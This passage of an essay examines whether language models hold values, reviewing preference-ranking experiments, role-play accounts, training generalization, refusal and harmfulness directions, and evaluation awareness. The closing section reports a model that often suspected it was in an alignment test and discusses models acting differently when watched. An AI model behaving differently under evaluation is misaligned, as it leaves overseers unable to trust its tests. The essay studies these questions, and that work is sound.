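| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

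The test is strict, because a model with an independent 8% chance of a reversal at each of the six steps up a ladder would pass only about 61% of comparisons. Mazeika and colleagues could find very few circles in the same kind of model because three random outcomes are usually far apart, whereas neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together. Ajayi and colleagues also found that, for about 95% of ladders, a statement's position on its ladder helped to predict choices they had left out of the fit. So the models respond to improvements, but not reliably enough to preserve the whole order.

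The test is also too lenient in one respect. A program that always rejected the ladder statement would pass every comparison, because the rate at which it chose that statement would never fall. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its average results were notably flat, and with reasoning it showed a statistically clear trend in only 58% of comparisons. A flat result is correct if the other statement is much better or worse than all seven versions, but it provides little evidence that the model's preferences are finely graded.

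Reasoning models passed 89% of comparisons on ladders about life and species but only 39% on those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in the text they learned from. If that is right, we may be able to attribute some values to a model with much more confidence than others.

### Working for a preferred outcome

A model gives up nothing by choosing "A" or "B". In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models would do better work for outcomes they preferred. Zhou and Ackerman first repeated the paired choices for religions, animals, countries and policies. Utilities fitted to some of the choices predicted 94.4% of the rest, so this part of *Utility Engineering* replicated well.

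They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that, if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. Each pair of prompts differed only in whether the model had ranked that outcome high or low. Other language models judged the results without knowing what the prompts had promised. In further experiments, the researchers changed other parts of the prompt:

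| First prompt | Second prompt | How often judges preferred the work from the first |
|---|---|---|
| Promises an outcome the model ranked high | Promises an outcome the model ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to perform well | Does not | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promises to fund a harmful cause | Mentions no sponsor or cause | 40.5% |

The prospect of outcomes the models preferred made no detectable difference to the quality of their work. They had not already been doing their best, since urging them to perform well did improve their work. Larger differences in utility didn't improve it either, and the models wrote no better to save 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake. Letting them reason before writing essays didn't change the result.

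Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the paired choices do not reveal desires that motivate the models' work. Their results are strong evidence against treating the fitted utilities as general motives, but they don't show that the models have no values. A model might work equally hard whoever benefits, as a conscientious translator might, or it might not believe that the sponsor exists. The models did do worse work for harmful causes, which could mean that an aversion to harm affects their work as well as their paired choices. The drop in quality could also be a side effect of training the models to refuse harmful requests.

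Preferences may still carry over to other kinds of behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Anthropic's assessment of its Claude 4 models, quoted in Daily Nous (2025), found that Claude avoided potentially harmful activities in several kinds of experiment. Avoiding harm is so far a better candidate for a stable value than the ranking of countries.

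### The model and the character

The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), says that language models plausibly have beliefs and desires if interpretationism is correct. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationists can attribute such states to very simple creatures without first deciding whether those creatures are conscious or intelligent.

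Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, but this approach need not support the values that *Utility Engineering* reports. An interpretationist looks for the desires that make the best sense of everything a chatbot does, of which choices between pairs of outcomes are a tiny part. A desire to do what users ask explains far more of a chatbot's behaviour than a preference for Japanese lives. That desire would also explain why the models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment worked harder when the prompt urged them to but not when it promised something they had ranked highly. Chai and Railton (2025) similarly observe in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people who operate AI agents still specify most of the agents' goals.

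Another view is that a chatbot's apparent desires belong to a character. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) propose using everyday psychological terms for the role a model plays, without attributing human characteristics to the model itself. The forum essay *the void* similarly distinguishes the simulator, which is the language model, from the character it simulates.

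An experiment in *Utility Engineering* supports this distinction. The researchers told a language model that it was a particular politician and fitted utilities to its answers. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. If a fitted ranking were enough to have values, the same network would have both Sanders's values and Trump's. It seems better to say that the network can produce orderly answers for many characters.

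The assistant could still be a special case, because further training makes it the character that normally answers. Ajayi and colleagues cite research suggesting that personas correspond to stable patterns inside the network. A defender of the role-play view can accept this, since a network may need a stable internal representation of any character it plays well. It is more useful, then, to ask how far the assistant's apparent values persist as circumstances change, and whether any state inside the network produces the choices those values would explain.

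In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs and desires. They argue that the models meet important conditions for having internal representations, but that the evidence about stable dispositions to act is inconclusive. Dung and Thormann (2026) use "inflationists" for those who think mental states are important in explaining what models can do.

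Sceptics doubt that language models have the mental states such explanations assume. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. If they are right, a model that answers "A" has not stated a preference. Currie, in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, holds that ChatGPT lacks the beliefs and desires typical of people and animals, and the interests and needs that people have.

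Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a pattern in a model's answers could still help us predict what it will do. Their argument counts against reading the answers as sincere testimony, so someone who wants to attribute values to the model would have to rely on its behavior and the causes of that behavior.

### Training that carries over

If training gives a model a value, the model should act on that value in situations unlike those it was trained on. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (May 2026) tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. The test differed substantially from the training because the model had to decide what to do itself. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems, and on documents about Anthropic's statement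 of how Claude should act, also helped.

When the researchers instead trained a model on cases like those in the test, it scored better on the test but not on separate audits. This model is more like the mouse with a habit of going right than the mouse that wants cheese.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, which show that some training generalizes well and that more direct training may not. So we can't infer that a model holds a value generally just because developers trained it to. We need evidence about how that model behaves outside its training.

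Carry-over to new situations is good evidence that a model has learned more than a long list of separate responses, but it doesn't prove that the model has a desire. The model could have learned to recognise what a well-behaved assistant would do and to do it in many new situations. On the role-play view, it would still be playing a part, only in more situations.

### Changing what is inside

A better test of whether a state works as a value is to change it and see which choices change. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues took a step in this direction by retraining Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In free answers, the retrained model named its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%. This would make sense if the same internal ranking guided both the choices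 and the free answers. However, retraining adjusts the entire network, so it could have changed each separately. They left direct changes to the internal representations for future work.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues found a pattern of activity in 13 chat models that controls whether they refuse requests. Removing the pattern stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. On its own, this looks more like a switch than a value, because adding the pattern made the models refuse even when there was nothing to object to.

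In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a pattern, distinct from the one for refusal, that represents how harmful a request is. Strengthening this harmfulness pattern could make a model treat a harmless request as harmful. Strengthening the refusal pattern tended to make the model refuse without changing its assessment of the harm. So the harmfulness pattern works somewhat like a belief about harm, while the refusal pattern helps produce the refusal.

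This comes closer to meeting the causal-role criterion than anything the probes found, because changing the belief-like state changes how the model treats the request. But if the model has an aversion to harm, changing its assessment of harm should also affect its advice, its plans and how well it works for a harmful cause. For the ranking of countries, the equivalent experiment would raise the internal utility of saving lives in one country and test whether the model then favoured that country in donation advice or wrote better essays on its behalf. If only the answers to paired questions changed, we would have found what produces those answers, but not a general motive.

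### Models that suspect a test

All the behavioural evidence is weaker if models can tell when someone is testing them. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result, but in those cases a model that avoids harm would look the same as one that does so only when it suspects a test.

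This problem especially affects the paired choices. Few users would ask a chatbot to choose between a kayak and a fall in global poverty by answering with a single letter, and nobody could provide whichever it chose. Repeating such questions, or translating them into more languages, shows that the answers are stable but not that the model would give them if it thought the outcome depended on its choice. Zhou and Ackerman's writing tasks look more like ordinary work, although a sponsor's promise to save 1,000 lives in return for the best essay may also make a model suspicious.
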